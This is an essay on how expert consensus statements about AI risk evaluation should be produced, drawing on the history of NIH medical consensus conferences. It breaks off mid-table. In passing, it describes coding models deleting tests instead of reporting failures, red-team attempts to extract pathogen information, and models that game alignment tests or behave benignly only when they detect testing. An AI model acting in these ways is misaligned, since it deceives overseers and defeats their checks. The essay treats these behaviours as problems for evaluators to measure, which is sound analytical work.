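# How expert consensus statements on AI risk evaluation should be produced and graded

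## What a consensus statement on AI evaluation is, and which ones exist

An AI evaluation is a test that produces evidence about what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Companies run evaluations before they release a model. Government institutes and third-party evaluators (organisations that test systems they did not build) also run them. A consensus statement is a document in which a defined group of experts uses a stated procedure to set out what it agrees on. Medical experts have written such statements since the 1970s. AI experts began writing them about evaluations only in the past few years, and the international network of government institutes that work on AI testing finished its first guidance document in July 2026.

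Casper and Mindermann (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that regulations and company commitments now make the release of AI systems that cost billions of dollars depend on risk assessments. The EU AI Act also requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which presupposes some agreement about method. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) treats what that state of the art is as an open question, and one that would be worth having scientists answer collectively.

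### Kinds of AI evaluation

Automated capability tests are usually the cheapest to run. Evaluators give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, and software grades the answers, often with a second language model as the judge. A standard set of this kind is called a benchmark. Governments have started to use benchmarks for security purposes. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry, with CAISSI, the AI centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

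Agent tests give a model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and let it work through a multi-step task. One popular benchmark consists of software tasks that take human professionals from seconds to hours, and evaluators record how reliably the model completes them. Casper and Mindermann warn that results may depend heavily on the scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies the model with tools and memory, and they want evaluators to document the scaffold.

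Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person. Researchers might give one group of volunteers a chatbot and another group only an internet search, set both groups the same laboratory-planning problem, and compare how they do. NIST opened a draft guide to such studies for comment on 24 November 2026, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's current term for AI.)

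Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it has a choice. Evaluators could give a coding model a program that cannot pass its checks, then count how often the model deletes the checks instead of reporting the failure. Safeguard tests, or red-teaming, measure how well a system's protections hold up under attack. Testers might try to trick a model into answering questions it should refuse, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and record how often they succeed and how much work it takes.

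A judgement about risk usually needs several of these at once. A high capability score matters less if the safeguards hold. A low score may only mean that the testers put little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. Experts who agree on how to run a multiple-choice benchmark have therefore agreed on only one input to the judgement.

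### Four kinds of document

Several kinds of document are called consensus documents. An evidence synthesis summarises what studies have found and need not make recommendations. A consensus statement reports what the members of a defined group agree on. A guideline makes recommendations, and a good one lets the reader trace each recommendation to its evidence. A technical standard sets requirements precise enough for an auditor to check, so a contract or law can refer to it.

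Voluntary guidance can become a standard over time. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but does not want to impose requirements itself.

An open letter resembles a consensus statement but lacks the procedure. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models) to embed independent evaluators who keep full editorial control. The list of signatories doesn't show how many experts read the text and declined to sign, so its length doesn't measure agreement in the field. AEF-1, from the same group, is instead a standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. According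 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, so outsiders cannot assess or rely on whatever agreement lies behind it.

### Certainty, agreement and strength

Readers of expert statements tend to confuse three separate judgements. Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that a finding is close to the truth, given all the evidence for it. Agreement is the share of a panel that endorses a statement. Strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel advises an action.

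A panel of twenty experts might unanimously agree that evaluators should keep the complete transcript of every test run. Agreement would be 100 per cent, but certainty that the practice leads to more accurate verdicts about risk would be low if the panel had no studies showing this, only a few anecdotes in which someone read the logs and found a bug or a model that had cheated. The panel could still strongly recommend the practice, because storage is cheap and nobody can recover a transcript that was never saved.

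A panel can also be nearly certain of a finding but divided over what to recommend. For example, a panel could be almost certain that models generally score higher when evaluators pay for them to reason longer. The same panel might split evenly on whether a small evaluator with little money must pay for the longest setting, because that is a question about costs, and so give only weak advice. GRADE, the rating system most widely used in medicine, rates the certainty of evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately for this reason.

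AI evaluation results often come with error bars that look like a statement of certainty. When the UK and US institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, they included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the success rates with 95% confidence intervals. These intervals describe the statistical noise in the benchmark score, but most of the uncertainty for a policymaker is about how well that score predicts what a real attacker could do against a defended company.

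### The main documents

The fullest agreement between governments on evaluation methods is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network reached what NIST (2026) called a "preliminary consensus" at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and published it in February 2026.

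The Network's July document gives third-party evaluators mostly practical advice. Evaluators should define in advance what they want to measure and explain why they think the chosen test measures it (construct validity). They should divide the test items into three separate sets: about two to five items for exploring how the model responds, a tuning set of roughly 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings, and a final set of 20 to 30 per cent that they leave unseen until the end. They should check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. If a model's output shows that it recognised the test as a test, they should report this, since evaluation awareness can change how a model behaves. They should not treat the absence of such signs as proof that the model did not recognise the test.

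The scope is narrow, however. The Network confines itself to automated evaluations, largely of capabilities, that someone else has already built. How to build an evaluation is out of scope, and so is how to interpret the results. The Network also sets aside:

- safeguard testing and red-teaming;
- agent evaluations, although it thinks many of its practices apply to them;
- expert capability assessment, where specialists judge whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level;
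- propensity evaluations;
- human uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, a new type that sets models long, untidy tasks in real settings.

Starting with automated tests is understandable, since new evaluators will probably run those first, but much of the evidence about severe risks comes from the excluded types. Casper and Mindermann write that several developers can no longer rule out a high level of biological misuse risk based on their evaluations, and they call for research in response, including uplift studies. The July document offers an evaluator facing that problem little beyond pointers to other people's guidance. The Network plans to cover agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

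The Network's document contains no rating of evidence, no record of a vote, no list of panel members and no declaration of interests. Nearly all its advice takes the form "evaluators should", even though the grounds for that advice vary widely. The Network calls tuning on the items that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, but describes the 70 to 80 per cent share for the tuning set as a starting point that depends on the case. A careful reader can tell from this wording which advice is firmer. Much of the other advice has no such wording, and the Network has no common scale for showing how firm each recommendation is.

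Much of this guidance builds on an American text, NIST AI 800-2. CAISSI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments from anyone until 31 March. The Network still listed it as an initial public draft in July. CAISI based the practices on its own measurement research and its work with US AI companies. It asked commenters which practices are still emerging and which already count as best practice. If the final text includes the answers, they would provide a rough rating of maturity. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that CAISI does not plan to publish the responses, so readers of the final version may never learn how much of it drew objections. NIST has since moved on to other drafts, including a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments,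 described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The International AI Safety Report is an evidence synthesis chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments. It grew out of the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, and a second edition followed in 2026. The 2025 edition involved 96 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Bommasani explains that its writers did not require peer review and judged sources by their originality, their impact, and how openly they addressed their methods, prior work, limitations and opposing views. These criteria determine which sources are included, but not how much a reader should trust each finding.

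Singapore's document is a full consensus statement, but it covers research priorities. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met in May 2026, including academics, officials and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The writers started from a synthesis of existing research proposals, sent it to a steering committee of 14 and to all participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Casper and Mindermann mention no vote in their account of this process, so the claim of broad consensus rests on how the writers read the comments. They acknowledge uneven evidence in one place, where they say that the practices behind a companion report's ten principles for managing AI agents vary considerably in maturity.

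The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, issues short briefs based on its member companies' experience. Its 2024 brief on safety evaluations describes its best practices as "early". The briefs are a useful record of what developers accept, but they come from the organisations whose products the evaluations test.

| Document | Kind | Who wrote it | Procedure | Treatment of evidence |
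|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network best practice, July 2026 | Guideline | Government institutes of ten members | Agreement among institutes; no vote on record | No rating |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Guideline | CAISI | Public comment | Comments sought on which practices are still emerging |
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence synthesis | Independent experts under Bengio | Expert writing group with government-nominated advisers | Authors' judgement of sources (2025 edition) |
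| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Consensus statement on research priorities | Over 100 participants from 13 countries | Rounds of comment | Remarks on maturity in the text |
| Frontier Model Forum briefs | Industry guidance | Forum staff and member companies | Discussion among members | 2024 evaluation brief labels its practices "early" |

None of these procedures measures agreement numerically, although a Delphi study of evaluation practices in 2026 had experts rate statements anonymously over several rounds.

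### Does AI have a way of forming consensus?

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, thinks that AI policy has many sources of new evidence, a few attempts at synthesis, and no real mechanism for forming consensus. He defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He thinks the process must be legitimate, which requires that the participants are scientists and that other scientists can easily join. It must also be credible, so it has to rest on evidence and be free of outside coercion.

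Bommasani would give the task of building consensus to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024. He would leave the International AI Safety Report to synthesize research and report any consensus others reach, because it already takes over a hundred people many months to produce. He considers the AI summits too close to politics. In 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke there of addressing the full spectrum of AI risk, while in 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity. Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors seek agreement through reasoning instead of votes and describe any disagreement they cannot resolve. He suggests starting with cheap pilots: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates accompanied by opinion surveys. He gives two example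 subjects for consensus, one of which is the choice of evaluations.

Bommasani argues that NeurIPS is a fitting place to address policy, though many computer scientists would say that a scientific conference should stay out of it. He notes that peer review already makes NeurIPS a place where consensus forms, that it already accepts papers on AI policy, and that its remit has widened since 1987. He also argues that consensus is possible even if AI researchers disagree deeply, because climate scientists disagreed vehemently too, and people who differ on fundamentals can still agree on how to measure something. For instance, experts dispute how much risk the open release of models adds, but many now accept that this added ("marginal") risk is the quantity to estimate.

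The example is fair, but it also suggests that such agreement has limits, since experts agreed on what to estimate and still disputed the estimate. Bommasani reports the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus favours quantified, expected outcomes and can play down extreme ones, and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He is less convincing on industry influence. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding and has industry people in its leadership, and proposes to manage this much as the conference handles conflicts of interest in paper review. But those rules stop people from judging a colleague's paper, whereas a panel on evaluations would decide which tests its members' employers have to run, with far more money at stake.

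Bommasani's claim of a complete void was somewhat too strong even in 2025, since his list of alternatives leaves out the first Singapore meeting, held that April. Two official panels have also appeared. The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after he had written his paper. In a footnote, he calls its exact function unclear and its future doubtful, given President Trump's remarks at the UN that September. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research in reports that inform policy without prescribing it, which makes it closer to the International AI Safety Report than to a body that establishes what a field agrees on. The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the EU's AI Office, can alert it to systemic risks, and help develop evaluation methods. That panel could do a lot to settle what "state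 of the art" means in European law, but it would do so as a regulator's adviser, with a limited membership selected by the European Commission.

The Network has made the most progress on method. Companies and civil society groups attended its 2026 meeting in Seoul, but the Network describes the July document as developed from its members' own work, and researchers outside the member institutes had no evident way to take part. The document therefore falls short of the openness Bommasani asks for. The gap he describes has narrowed on how to run automated benchmarks. But the Network ruled the interpretation of results out of scope, so the gap is as wide as before on the question a regulator would most like answered, which is what a given result implies about risk.

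## What medical consensus conferences achieved and why they were given up

American medicine once lacked a mechanism for forming consensus, as Bommasani says AI policy does now. In 1977 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began holding consensus development conferences. At each one, a panel of about a dozen people heard evidence about a disputed test or treatment and wrote an agreed statement within three days. The panels had produced more than 160 statements by the time NIH retired the program in 2013, according to NIH's *Consensus Development Program*, and many other countries had used the program as a model.

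Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, came up with the idea for the conferences. He modeled them on the Science Court, a 1970s proposal for settling technical disputes before scientist judges, with an advocate for each side who could cross-examine the other. *Consensus Development at NIH* (Jacoby 1993) traces the program's weaknesses to the parts of the proposal that NIH dropped. Jacoby, who had worked in the office that ran the conferences, complains that NIH left out cross-examination and chose the topics and participants itself, with little input from the doctors and insurers who were supposed to use the results.

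### How a conference worked

Baratz's *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program* describes the procedure in the late 1980s. Planning a conference took 12 to 15 months. The topic had to matter to public health and involve either a scientific controversy or a gap between what researchers knew and what doctors did. There also had to be enough evidence to answer the questions without relying mainly on the panel's values. Politics sometimes influenced the choice of topic. In 1980 staff at the responsible NIH institute judged liver transplantation largely experimental, but media coverage of sick children and pressure from Congress led NIH to hold a conference on it in 1983.

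A planning committee of NIH staff, outside experts and the future panel chair wrote four to six questions, mostly about benefits, risks and which patients should get the treatment. Baratz cites a count in which only five of 84 questions from the early 1980s dealt with economic, legal or ethical matters. A question left off the list could still come up at the conference. Before the conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness, the planners dropped the question of whether aspirin was linked to it, because they thought science could not yet answer it. The audience and some panellists raised the question anyway, and the panel added a short passage about it. Within a year the US Centers for Disease Control made a fairly definitive statement on the subject.

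NIH first tried "balanced" panels, with equal numbers of advocates on each side, but their discussions tended to turn into unproductive argument. It then moved to "neutral" panels, and staff searched the literature to check that no candidate had published a position on the topic. Panels included researchers, practising clinicians, statisticians or epidemiologists, and members of the public such as patients, lawyers or ethicists. Federal employees could not serve. Jacoby recalls several conferences where the chair was still doing research on the topic or held an advocacy position, despite these rules.

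A panel without specialists in the topic depends heavily on what other people tell it. Experts testified in public for a day and a half, usually for 15 to 30 minutes each, with about half an hour of discussion for every hour of talks. The panel and an audience of 200 to 1,100 people could question them. Jacoby thinks this format was too gentle, because speakers presented as they would at a scientific meeting and had no formal chance to challenge each other. The panel therefore had to reconcile conflicting data on its own.

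The panel had very little time to agree on a text. On the second afternoon it met in closed session until it had one, sometimes into the early hours of the morning. On the third morning the chair read the draft aloud, the audience commented, and the panel revised it. The panel met the press that afternoon. Members could propose changes for about two more weeks, but these were mostly stylistic.

Panels had no standard definition of consensus. They could print a minority opinion, but by 1990 only two panels had done so. A press conference was waiting, so anyone who still disagreed at two in the morning had to decide whether the objection was worth holding up everyone else. NIH's child health institute used a slower method. It convened panels 12 to 18 months ahead, had them write a fully referenced draft report, and circulated the draft for comment before the public meeting. This cost about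 $275,000 per conference, far more than the usual method.

### Did doctors change what they did?

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the program in the 1980s. Its researchers took 12 recommendations from four conferences, on breast cancer surgery, steroid receptor tests in breast cancer, caesarean birth and coronary bypass surgery. They reviewed the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington state, comparing care in the 24 months before each conference with care 13 to 24 months after it. The conferences were moderately successful at reaching their intended audience of doctors but mostly failed to change what those doctors did.

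A result like that could mean either that doctors ignored the advice or that they were already following it. Kanouse, Brook and colleagues (1989) give RAND's full findings in *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment*. Baratz reports that they advised NIH to check what doctors were already doing before it chose a topic. Jacoby gives examples of conferences that came too late. Clinicians had already turned against radical mastectomy for local breast cancer when panels considered it in 1979 and 1980, and CT scanners were in wide use before the 1981 conference on them.

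The philosopher Miriam Solomon makes a more general criticism about timing. She argues that NIH usually held its conferences after the relevant experts had settled the matter among themselves, so the panels added little to what the field knew and mainly spread an existing conclusion with the authority of an independent jury. Her history of how medicine produces knowledge begins with these panels, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Making Medical Knowledge*. NIH's later criteria partly support her argument. NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program* says a conference was for topics where "a strong body of evidence" existed but had not yet reached widespread practice.

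Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel dispute this. They distinguish agreement among researchers from agreement at the boundary between science and society, where practitioners and the public also have a say in what the findings mean for them. A conference could come too late to help researchers agree and still be useful for reaching the second kind of agreement. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* takes a middle position and proposes reviewing the old conferences to see whether and how the public forum changed the recommendations. That would be worth doing because the dispute is partly about facts. But if Solomon is right that the conferences mainly spread conclusions, RAND's results are more damaging, because they suggest the conferences did this badly.

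The liver transplant conference shows that a consensus conference could come at the right time. Medicare, the government insurance program for older and disabled people, needed to decide whether to pay for the operation, and it decided to do so soon after the panel issued its statement. Jacoby calls this a rare case of need and response coming together. Other critics, cited by Baratz, objected that payment shaped the discussion while the official questions covered only technical matters. Both views can be right. The conference mattered because Medicare had a decision to make, but the panel's statement left out the cost of that decision.

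The program might also have influenced research, since each panel ended by listing what scientists should study next. In *Impact of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program*, Portnoy, Miller and colleagues looked for related research projects that NIH funded after six conferences held between 1998 and 2001. It is hard to tell whether the conferences led to such funding, because NIH institutes proposed many of the topics themselves and might well have funded work on them anyway.

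### Agreement on thin evidence

Petr Skrabanek, a physician and well-known sceptic of preventive medicine, thought consensus conferences were misconceived. Skrabanek (1990) argues in *Nonsensus Consensus* that a lack of consensus in science leads people to do more experiments, and that it leads them to assemble a committee only in medicine. He thought that careful selection of participants guaranteed the result, with perhaps one token dissenter who got no space in the report. He also complained that panels issued recommendations without reference to the original data, yet lawyers could use the recommendations against doctors who had not followed them.

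Skrabanek borrowed an illustration from the physicist Richard Feynman. Nobody may look at the Emperor of China, so to find the length of his nose you ask many experts to estimate it and average their answers. With enough experts the average is very precise, but you have learned nothing about the nose. The illustration is a good warning against treating agreement as certainty. It is unfair to the NIH panels in one respect, because they did look at evidence, though too quickly. Skrabanek's main example was also a report by a separate body, the National Cholesterol Education Program. His advice to do more experiments is sound for researchers, but it does not help a doctor who has a patient to treat this week.

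Skrabanek thought NIH called conferences because experts disagreed, whereas Solomon thinks the experts mostly agreed already. The program held both kinds of conference, and the 1984 one on cholesterol was closer to Skrabanek's description. That panel advised all Americans from the age of two to eat less fat and cholesterol. But the trial at the centre of the debate had tested a drug, cholestyramine, on men at high risk of heart disease. The drug reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 19 per cent but made little difference to deaths overall. Edward Ahrens, a critic whom Baratz cites, called the panel's use of such trials "unjustifiable extrapolations".

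Ahrens's objection was about indirectness, the gap between what a study tested and what the decision is about. The gap here was very wide, because the study tested a drug in high-risk men and the panel's advice covered the diet of small children. Jacoby adds that the speakers did not adequately represent the opposing view. In the 1990s, trials of statins showed that lowering cholesterol saves lives among people at high risk. This supported the panel's underlying theory well, but the trials provided no evidence about what two-year-olds should eat.

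In 1989 NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, how to improve the program. The Institute of Medicine's *Consensus Development at the NIH* acknowledges that the review committee held only a one-day meeting and had little money, so it relied on earlier studies and on its members' experience. Its main advice on running a conference, which it gave in 1990, stands in the Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Function*:

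- Staff should present the evidence in a standard format, with a grade for its quality.
- Where the data allow, analysts should carry out a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results from several studies) before the panel meets.
- The panel should agree on a definition of consensus before it starts, and print that definition in its statement.
- The statement should include well-reasoned minority opinions, or note that there were none.
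- The panel should not have to defer to a single member for crucial expertise.

The committee also wanted panels to consider costs and ethics. The Institute of Medicine's *Recommendations for Program Structure* advises NIH to hold fewer conferences and do them properly if it cannot pay for all this. It also suggests, as a possible model for grading evidence, a scale that ranks randomised trials highest and expert opinion, including the reports of expert committees, lowest. By that standard, a consensus statement is among the weakest kinds of evidence, and its value depends on the studies it is based on.

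### Mammograms for women in their forties

The best-known test of the format was the January 1997 conference on whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of NIH, had stopped recommending them for this age group in 1993. New results from Swedish trials then led its director, Richard Klausner, to ask for the conference. Experts still disagreed strongly about the question, so Solomon's criticism about timing hardly applies.

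Thirty-two speakers presented evidence over a day and a half. According to The Cancer Letter's *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* (1997), the panel finished its draft at 3:15 a.m. The chair, the epidemiologist Leon Gordis, read it out at nine, and people were queuing about ten deep at the microphones before he had finished. They questioned the panel for an hour and a half, and many asked why the draft barely mentioned the Swedish results. The radiologist Daniel Kopans said that releasing it uncorrected would be "fraudulent".

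The panel had little technical support, as one exchange showed. The statistician Donald Berry told the audience that he had run a meta-analysis himself to check that the new data did not change the overall findings much. When asked whether the panel had any other statistician, Gordis said no. Seven years earlier, the Institute of Medicine had asked for meta-analyses to be done in advance and for panels not to rely on one expert.

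The final text, NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997), is more informative than the draft. The majority found no difference in breast cancer deaths during the first seven years or so after screening began. After about ten years, the combined trials showed a 16 per cent reduction, with a confidence interval from 2 to 28 per cent, though some of that benefit might have come from mammograms the women had after turning 50. About 2,500 women would need regular screening to extend one life. As many as three in ten women who started annual screening at 40 would have an abnormal result within a decade, and most of these would be false alarms. The majority concluded that the data did not justify telling all women in their forties to have mammograms. They said each woman should decide for herself, and insurers should pay if she chose screening.

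Two members, the radiologist Daniel Sullivan and the gynaecologist Ruthann Zern, wrote a minority report. Their estimate of the reduction in deaths, 17 per cent, was almost identical to the majority's. They called it statistically significant and recommended routine screening. The panel disagreed about how much of the benefit came from screening before 50, how seriously to take harms such as false alarms and the treatment of very early cancers, and how much proof a recommendation needs. The majority wanted stronger evidence for advice to a whole healthy population than for a doctor's advice to one patient, whereas Sullivan and Zern would give the same advice to a relative, a patient and the public. More trial data could settle how much of the benefit came from screening before 50, but not how much proof a recommendation needs. The format gave the panel no way to report its certainty about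 the benefit separately from the strength of its recommendation, which GRADE later made possible.

According to NIH, the whole panel had reached consensus at the end of the conference, and the two dissenters changed their position in the following weeks. But The Cancer Letter reported that Sullivan and another member, the breast surgeon Jeanne Petrek, were already saying that they favoured annual mammograms when the panel presented its draft. In February a panel member resigned over what a headline in The Cancer Letter's *Senate To NCI* (1997) called a "one-sided" document. The panel list had 13 names in January but 12 in the final statement, which omits Petrek. The published split of ten to two therefore understates the disagreement. Even so, the minority report was only the third in 103 conferences.

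The reaction was fierce, and much of it came from people with power over NIH. Klausner publicly disagreed with the panel on the day, though he later said he accepted its conclusions and objected to its tone. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the subcommittee that handled NIH's budget, called a hearing. Diagnostic Imaging's *Discord over breast screening continues* reports that Senator Olympia Snowe introduced legislation to make NCI reissue its old guidelines, while Representative Jerrold Nadler planned a bill to guarantee insurance coverage. By mid-February the Senate had told NCI to return to its earlier advice. Gordis said nothing had prepared him for the "venomous" response, according to The Epidemiology Monitor.

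Other panels soon reached the opposite conclusion from much the same trials. An American Cancer Society workshop decided that the data proved mammography effective for women under 50 (*American Cancer Society contradicts NIH on mammography*, 1997). Klausner passed the question to NCI's own advisory board, which recommended a mammogram every one to two years for women in their forties. Diagnostic Imaging's *NCI moves to resolve controversy over mammography screening* notes that the board had considered the updated results from the January conference. Later recommendations have not clearly supported either side. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, took a position close to the NIH majority's, but in 2024 it recommended screening every two years from age 40.

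The majority's caution was defensible, and a slower process would have met much of the same political anger, though critics of the format can point to the hurried draft and the late dissent. *Between Bench and Bedside* (2018), a history of the program, describes it as an unusual attempt to depoliticise its subject. In 1997 the neutral panel gave an answer that its sponsor and many senators disliked, which is some evidence of independence, but it had no means of getting that answer accepted.

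### Systematic reviews and the end of the program

NIH later fixed one of the most serious problems, which was how the panel got its evidence. In the 1980s an NIH coordinator decided how to search the literature, and much of the evidence reached the panel through the speakers. In the program's later years, an outside centre under contract to another federal agency prepared a systematic review by searching for all the relevant studies under stated rules and appraising their quality. The panel received the review about six weeks before the conference. Three of the roughly 21 speakers presented it, and the other 18 or so were experts on the topic who might hold strong opinions.

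The panel could now check a speaker's claims against an independent account of the evidence, so a persuasive speaker or a lopsided programme was less likely to mislead it. The schedule hardly changed, though, and the panel still drafted its statement on the afternoon and evening of the second day. The reviews may also have made the conferences less necessary. The agency published each review when the conference ended, and any medical society could use it to write its own guideline without holding a public meeting.

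The program had been slowing down for years. It held about five conferences a year over its first two decades, then around three, and by 2012 roughly one. The last one listed in NIH's *Conference Statements*, on diagnosing diabetes in pregnancy, took place in March 2013. NIH said it retired the program because other organisations had taken up the work. Few had been reviewing evidence when the program began, but by 2013 the US Preventive Services Task Force, the Cochrane Collaboration and many others were doing so. This explanation is generous to the program and omits the disappointing results on doctors' behaviour. It is still plausible, because the criticisms were mostly decades old by then and the other organisations' reviews were more recent.

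Its successor has the more modest aim of identifying gaps in research. NIH began it in 2012 as a series of workshops on evidence and methods and renamed it Pathways to Prevention in 2013, according to slides shown at the American College of Epidemiology (2014). NIH thus kept the task closest to its own work, deciding what to study, and left clinical recommendations to others.

Those others had recently received eight standards to follow. Congress had asked the Institute of Medicine how to tell a reliable guideline from an unreliable one, and the institute set out the standards in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). They apply to guidelines, which are more detailed than NIH's statements were, but they are also useful for judging those statements.

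| 2011 standard | What it asks for | What NIH conferences did |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A public account of how the group worked and who paid | Public hearings and published rules, but closed drafting |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure, and limits on members with conflicts | No members with a financial or career stake in the topic |
| Composition of the group | Clinicians, methods experts, and patients or the public | Broadly the same mix, without people who had published on the topic |
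| Systematic review | A review that meets set standards, with contact between reviewers and panel | Only in later years |
| Ratings | For each recommendation, the reasoning, confidence in the evidence, strength, and any differences of opinion | No separate ratings in the 1997 statement; minority reports very rare |
| Wording | A precise action and the circumstances in which it applies | Often general; no detailed instructions for practice |
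| External review | Comment from all affected groups and the public, with a record of how the panel responded | One morning of audience comment |
| Updating | A date for the next review, and monitoring of new studies | No routine review; statements counted as "historical" after five years |

NIH's rules on independence were stricter than the 2011 standards, which allowed some panel members to have conflicts of interest. The conferences did worst on the standards that require time after the meeting. Their panels disbanded within weeks and redrafted their statements over lunch, so they could not keep watching the literature or record why they rejected each comment.

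The record is therefore stronger evidence against the three-day format than against expert panels. Neutral outsiders could weigh a technical dispute reasonably well, at least once someone had assembled the evidence for them. The overnight session saved money and kept the press conference on schedule, but it encouraged members to sign a text before they had worked out whether they agreed with it, as happened in 1997.

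AI evaluation is closer to medicine in 1977 than in 2013, since few organisations systematically review how well evaluation methods work. NIH's reason for closing its program therefore does not yet apply, and a conference might still help bring a dispute into the open. The International Network has already avoided the worst feature of the NIH format by taking seven months to turn its preliminary consensus into a finished document. However, it has no equivalent of the independent evidence review that NIH's panels eventually received before they met.

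## Deciding what to ask and collecting the evidence

Before a panel can review evidence, its organisers have to decide what to ask it, and whether the question is ready for a consensus statement at all. An AI body could adapt NIH's criteria for choosing topics into a short test:

- Is there evidence that bears on the question?
- Do experts disagree about facts, or about values?
- Would a statement change a decision that someone has to make?

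A panel is most useful when the disagreement is about facts. It can describe a dispute about values, but technical experts have no special authority to settle one. If the experts already agree, the panel may only spread their conclusion, which was Solomon's complaint about NIH. That can still be worth doing if practice lags behind.

### One question that is ready and one that is not

Companies often change a published benchmark before they run it. A panel could consider whether companies should also report the score under the rules the benchmark's makers recommend. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and had the model pick a single correct answer to each question. Both o3 and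 the earlier o1 scored 59 per cent, so the new model looked no better. SecureBio, which built the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

This question meets the criteria. One example is weak evidence, but researchers could easily collect more by running other benchmarks in both formats. The disagreement is mostly about a factual question, how much the format changes the result. The answer would also affect what companies publish and what European regulators accept as "state of the art".

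One question that fails is how likely a given model is to try to undermine human control, although it easily meets the third condition. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders want to slow development further. But she adds that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. Apollo Research (2026), a third-party evaluator, warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could look benign in a test and behave differently after release. More good scores of the same kind would therefore add little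 evidence. Experts also disagree about how much of this risk is acceptable, which is a matter of values.

A panel that put a probability on this today would risk settling the question too early. It could reasonably address a narrower question instead, such as which signs of evaluation awareness evaluators should look for and report.

The test carries a risk, because demands for better evidence can be a way of putting off action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 as precedents, and argues that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and deliberate about AI risks. Organisers who turn a question down should therefore say what research would make it ready. They should also make clear that a government may still need to act before then, since the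 test is for consensus statements and not for policies. Organisers can also misjudge whether a question passes, as NIH's planners did when they dropped the one about aspirin and Reye's syndrome.

### From a topic to a question

Medical reviewers turn a broad topic, such as whether mammography works, into a question they can answer by specifying the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). They use these to decide which studies to look for and which to leave out.

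A question for AI evaluation needs the same four parts, plus a fifth for the testing method. Medical reviewers usually deal with the method separately, when they decide which study designs to include. In AI evaluation, the method belongs in the question because the same model can score very differently with different tools or levels of elicitation. The table applies the format to a vague question, "Do chatbots help people make biological weapons?"

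| Part | Medical example | Equivalent in AI evaluation | The vague question, made specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Women in their forties | Who uses or attacks the system | People with little laboratory experience |
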